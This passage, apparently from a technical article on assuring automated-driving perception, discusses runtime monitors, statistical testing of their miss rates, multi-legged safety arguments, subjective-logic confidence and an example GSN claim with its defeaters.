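Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring properties taken directly from the safety case. For a car, "there is nothing solid in the path ahead" is closer to the safety goal than "this image resembles the training data". Depth and motion can reveal a solid object even if the detector has no label for it and draws no box.

*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023), from the car-parts supplier DENSO, tests a monitor for automated valet parking, in which an empty car drives itself to a parking space. The monitor, FuzzOD, estimates depth and motion from the camera images and checks whether the detector's output is consistent with them. It then uses fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, to convert any inconsistency into a risk level. When the researchers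 put animals in a simulated car park, the detector usually failed to recognise them, but the monitor raised the risk level and signalled another component to stop the car.

A confidence score could not have caught these misses, but the setting was an easy one. The car's speed limit was 2.8 metres per second and it could brake at 7 m/s², so it needed only about 56 centimetres to stop once the brakes were at full force. Esen and Liao give no miss rate or false alarm rate. FuzzOD's depth and motion estimator is itself a neural network, so it can receive inputs unlike its training data. A second monitor could check the first, but it would have the same problem if it were also learned.

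*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) compares the outputs of different parts of a perception system, such as a camera-based detector, a lidar-based detector and the software that fuses their results. If the lidar detector reports an obstacle 30 metres ahead and the camera detector reports none, a consistency test fails. One of the paper's algorithms then looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the test results. Others estimate the probability of each fault or learn to recognise patterns of failed tests.

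In realistic scenarios in a driving simulator with Apollo, Baidu's driving software, these monitors gave enough notice to stop the car before an accident. They typically ran in under five milliseconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels about 8 centimetres.

Comparing detectors has limits, which Antonante and colleagues analyse mathematically. When two detectors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the monitor cannot always identify which. More redundancy lets it identify more simultaneous faults. But if every detector misses the same object, they all agree and no consistency test fails. A camera and a lidar could both miss an object in heavy snow, or both detectors could miss a mattress if the developers trained them on the same labels.

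Antonante and colleagues also cite monitors that use predicted motion to verify detections. A pedestrian who stood at the kerb a moment ago should still be nearby, so a sudden disappearance from the detections is suspicious. This check can catch that kind of error, but not a failure to detect the pedestrian in the first place.

Relying on different cues from the perception system is the most promising way for a monitor to catch more of perception's errors. However, both demonstrations took place in simulators, so neither measures the share of hazardous perception errors that the monitor misses on real roads, which the formula needs.

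### What a test sample can support

Developers need a sample of perception errors to estimate the share that a monitor misses. If the monitor flags all 3,000 errors in a random, independent sample, they can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 0.1%, because a monitor that missed 0.1% of errors would have about a 5% chance of flagging all 3,000 (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05).

Each trial is a separate hazardous error, not a frame. If perception makes a hazardous error in 1% of encounters, developers need about 300,000 encounters to collect 3,000 errors, and if the rate falls to 0.01%, they need about 30 million. The monitor therefore becomes harder to test as perception improves. Developers can provoke more errors by adding artificial fog or deleting pixels, but the result applies only to errors of that kind.

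Littlewood and Rushby set two conditions for a valid statistical test. Each test case must be as likely to be selected as it is to occur in real operation, and the testers must have a sound way to decide whether the system responded correctly. Even then, they think random testing can feasibly provide strong evidence only for failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000 demands.

The 3,000 trials therefore support a claim only about the population they came from. If 1% of errors on the road are of kinds absent from the test population, and the monitor misses all of them, its overall miss rate could be 1.1%, which is 11 times the limit from the test. Developers cannot fill this gap by building a test set of unknown inputs, because they can only include inputs they have thought of.

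Random drives can help because they contain unforeseen objects at their natural frequency. The Good–Turing estimator can then estimate what share of future errors will be of kinds missing from the sample. If 25 of the 3,000 errors are the only ones of their kind in the sample, that share is about 0.8%. The estimate requires someone to sort the errors into kinds, and it assumes that the roads don't change. It covers only how often new kinds occur, so the monitor's miss rate on them remains unknown.

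### What a second argument leg adds

A monitor can also add confidence by serving as a second leg of the safety argument. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe a leg as evidence and assumptions that together support a claim with some level of confidence. They began a mathematical treatment of arguments with more than one leg in *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003) and developed it in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004).

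In one of their examples, the evidence leaves a 10% doubt about the claim even if the assumptions are true, and the assumptions have a 10% chance of being false. The authors pessimistically suppose that false assumptions make the claim false, so the total doubt is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1, or 19%, and the leg gives 81% confidence.

If two sound legs give no more confidence than one, adding a second leg of the same quality leaves a doubt of at most 0.1 × (1 − r) + r, where r is the probability that both legs rest on false assumptions.

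| Probability that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (the value under independence) | 89.1% |

The second leg adds between zero and about eight percentage points of confidence. A more generous calculation, in which the claim is certain whenever both legs are sound, gives 97.2% under independence, but Bloomfield and Littlewood call that assumption perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

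They also doubt that the assumptions would be independent. An engineer who finds that the tests did not match real operation has reason to suspect other misunderstandings. In the crossing example, the detector's leg relies on the assumption that the test images represent the road, and the monitor's leg relies on the assumption that the unfamiliar test images represent the unfamiliar things the car will meet. A team with a mistaken picture of the road could easily get both assumptions wrong.

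These gains require both legs to support the same claim. In the crossing example, G1 needs both G2 and G3, so the doubts about them add up. With 10% doubt about each, the probability that at least one is false can be as high as 20%. The monitor acts as a second leg only where it also catches the detector's errors on familiar inputs, which a novelty detector is not designed to do.

Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, likewise offer different calculations according to how independent and diverse the subclaims are.

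### Checking the steps of the argument

Engineers can check whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises before putting numbers on it. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) does this for a simple safety measure. A detector's box may cover only part of a pedestrian, and a planner might treat the uncovered part as free road. The measure enlarges every box by the largest factors needed on the training images, which are 1.9 in width and 1.2 in height in the paper's example.

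Their first safety argument had two premises: the training data is a faithful approximation of the ODD, and the enlarged boxes always cover the labelled boxes on the training images. The conclusion was that the enlarged boxes cover pedestrians throughout the ODD. When the researchers translated the argument into logic for a theorem prover, the conclusion did not follow. They had to add the premises that the labelled boxes cover the pedestrians and that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

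The premise about labels is a real safety condition that a reader of the diagram could easily overlook. A similar check exposes the gap in an argument that relies on G3 alone:

1. If an input is unfamiliar, the monitor flags it in time.
2. If the monitor flags an input in time, the car reacts safely.
3. Therefore, if perception is wrong, the car reacts safely.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that perception is wrong only on unfamiliar inputs. That premise is false, so no test of the monitor can make this version of the argument sound.

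Even if the argument is logically valid, its premises may be false. Cheng and colleagues take "faithful approximation" to mean that any behaviour found on every training image also holds on every image in the ODD, which they acknowledge is an extremely strong condition. If this condition held, a detector that worked on all its training images would need no monitor for unfamiliar inputs inside the ODD.

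They also warn about methods that combine confidence in separate pieces of evidence. Such a method could assign 100% confidence to their first argument if each premise had 100% confidence, even though the conclusion does not follow from the premises. They conclude that a combined figure is at best an upper bound on confidence in the conclusion.

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, address a different weakness, which is excessive trust in a test result. They use subjective logic, in which an opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, these are

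- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Herd and Burton use the example of a network that recognises signs for construction sites, where the car has to hand control back to its driver. The network recognised 470 of 480 signs, a recall of 98%. They express this result as an opinion with 0.975 belief, 0.021 disbelief and 0.004 uncertainty, which gives a 95% interval for recall of 95.6% to 99.1%. They then discount the opinion according to how much they trust its basis, multiplying belief and disbelief by a trust factor between 0 and 1 and moving the remainder into uncertainty. After they allowed for imperfect calibration, the low end of the interval was 94%, and they recommend that a safety argument assume a recall no higher than this.

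Data coverage matters much more. The low end is 91% if the dataset covers 99% of the listed combinations of conditions, and 70% if it covers 90%. The calculation is a useful warning, but it includes only conditions that someone has listed, such as fog, an icy road or night, so an unforeseen condition does not reduce the coverage figure.

The method can overrate a poor monitor when developers doubt their test data. If the monitor flags 10 of 100 hazardous errors, the opinion's expected value, which is belief plus half the uncertainty, is 11%. If the developers then apply a trust factor of 0.7 to account for their doubt, the expected value rises to 23%, because the method assumes a 50% success rate when there is no evidence. Herd and Burton avoid this by using the low end of the interval, and developers who adopt the method should do the same.

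The trust factors also depend partly on judgement. Herd and Burton say further studies must establish how well the resulting distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty. Research has since moved towards updating the figures after deployment, as in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026). This suits a monitor whose miss rate may change with the roads, provided the fleet operator has another way to discover silent failures.

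### A bounded claim in GSN

Salay and colleagues write each claim in their safety case template as a limit on a probability. They link the claims mathematically, so they generalise from a sample only where they introduce test evidence. The fragment below applies that approach to the crossing example, using hypothetical test results.

- **Goal B1.** When a pedestrian is at the crossing, a silent failure occurs on no more than 1 approach in 500.
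- **Context.** The car drives on UK roads, in daylight, in variable weather, at up to 60 km/h. The claim applies to one version of the detector, monitor, threshold and camera.
- **Context.** A silent failure is a perception error that would stop the car from braking in time, with no flag within one second of its first frame.
- **Assumptions.** After a flag, the car brakes at 6 m/s². Another component prevents self-driving outside the stated conditions. The mix of road users stays the same until the next test.
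- **Strategy.** Argue from a direct count of silent failures on recorded approaches that the developers did not use for training or for setting the threshold.
  - **Goal B2.** The recordings represent the approaches that the cars will make.
  - **Solution.** Records of a random draw from the fleet's own journeys.
  - **Goal B3.** The labels include every pedestrian.
  - **Solution.** A comparison of labels made by two people, who used lidar as well as camera data.
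  - **Goal B4.** The count supports the limit in B1 with 95% confidence.
  - **Solution.** Results from 25,000 separate approaches with 200 hazardous errors, of which the monitor flagged 170 in time.

The 30 unflagged errors are 0.12% of the approaches, and the 95% upper limit is 0.16%, which is within the 0.2% that B1 allows. This count does not assume that the detector and the monitor are independent, because the test ran them together. Without the monitor's flags, the rate would have been 0.8%. The one-second limit comes from the timing example, where a flag at that point leaves enough room for hard braking.

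Several defeaters remain, and each requires its own evidence.

| Defeater | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Many recordings show the same few crossings or people, so they are not independent | A count by crossing and by person |
| The average hides a group that the system often misses, like SMIRK's construction worker | Separate limits for each group, with enough examples of each |
| The labellers overlooked the same people as the detector | An audit with a sensor that neither the detector nor the monitor uses |
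| An update changes the detector's features or the monitor's scores | A repeat of the test before release |
| New kinds of vehicle or clothing appear on the road | Continued random sampling in the field |
| False alarms cause too many hard stops | A separate goal that limits unnecessary braking |

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists this kind of challenge as one of four ways to assess a safety case, alongside logical soundness, probability and the risks that remain. Counting the answered defeaters does not produce a probability. Herd and Burton describe a method that scores a claim 3/5 when engineers have eliminated three of its five defeaters, but they stress that this score does not mean 60% confidence.

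B1 is too weak for a real car. At the rate it permits, a car that met pedestrians at ten crossings a day would have a silent failure about every 50 days. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, developers would need about 30,000 approaches with no silent failures. For much lower rates, they would have to combine testing with other evidence, such as a simple braking channel that uses a different sensor.

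Even so, evidence can support or refute B1. G3 covers every kind of input and allows no misses, so one unflagged scooter rider refutes it, and no finite set of successful tests can establish it. Under B1, the same rider would be one of the 30 silent failures the developers have already counted.

B1 covers unfamiliar road users, but only in proportion to how often they appear. A kind of road user that appears on 1 approach in 25,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from the sample. B1 could be true even if the car missed this kind of road user every time.
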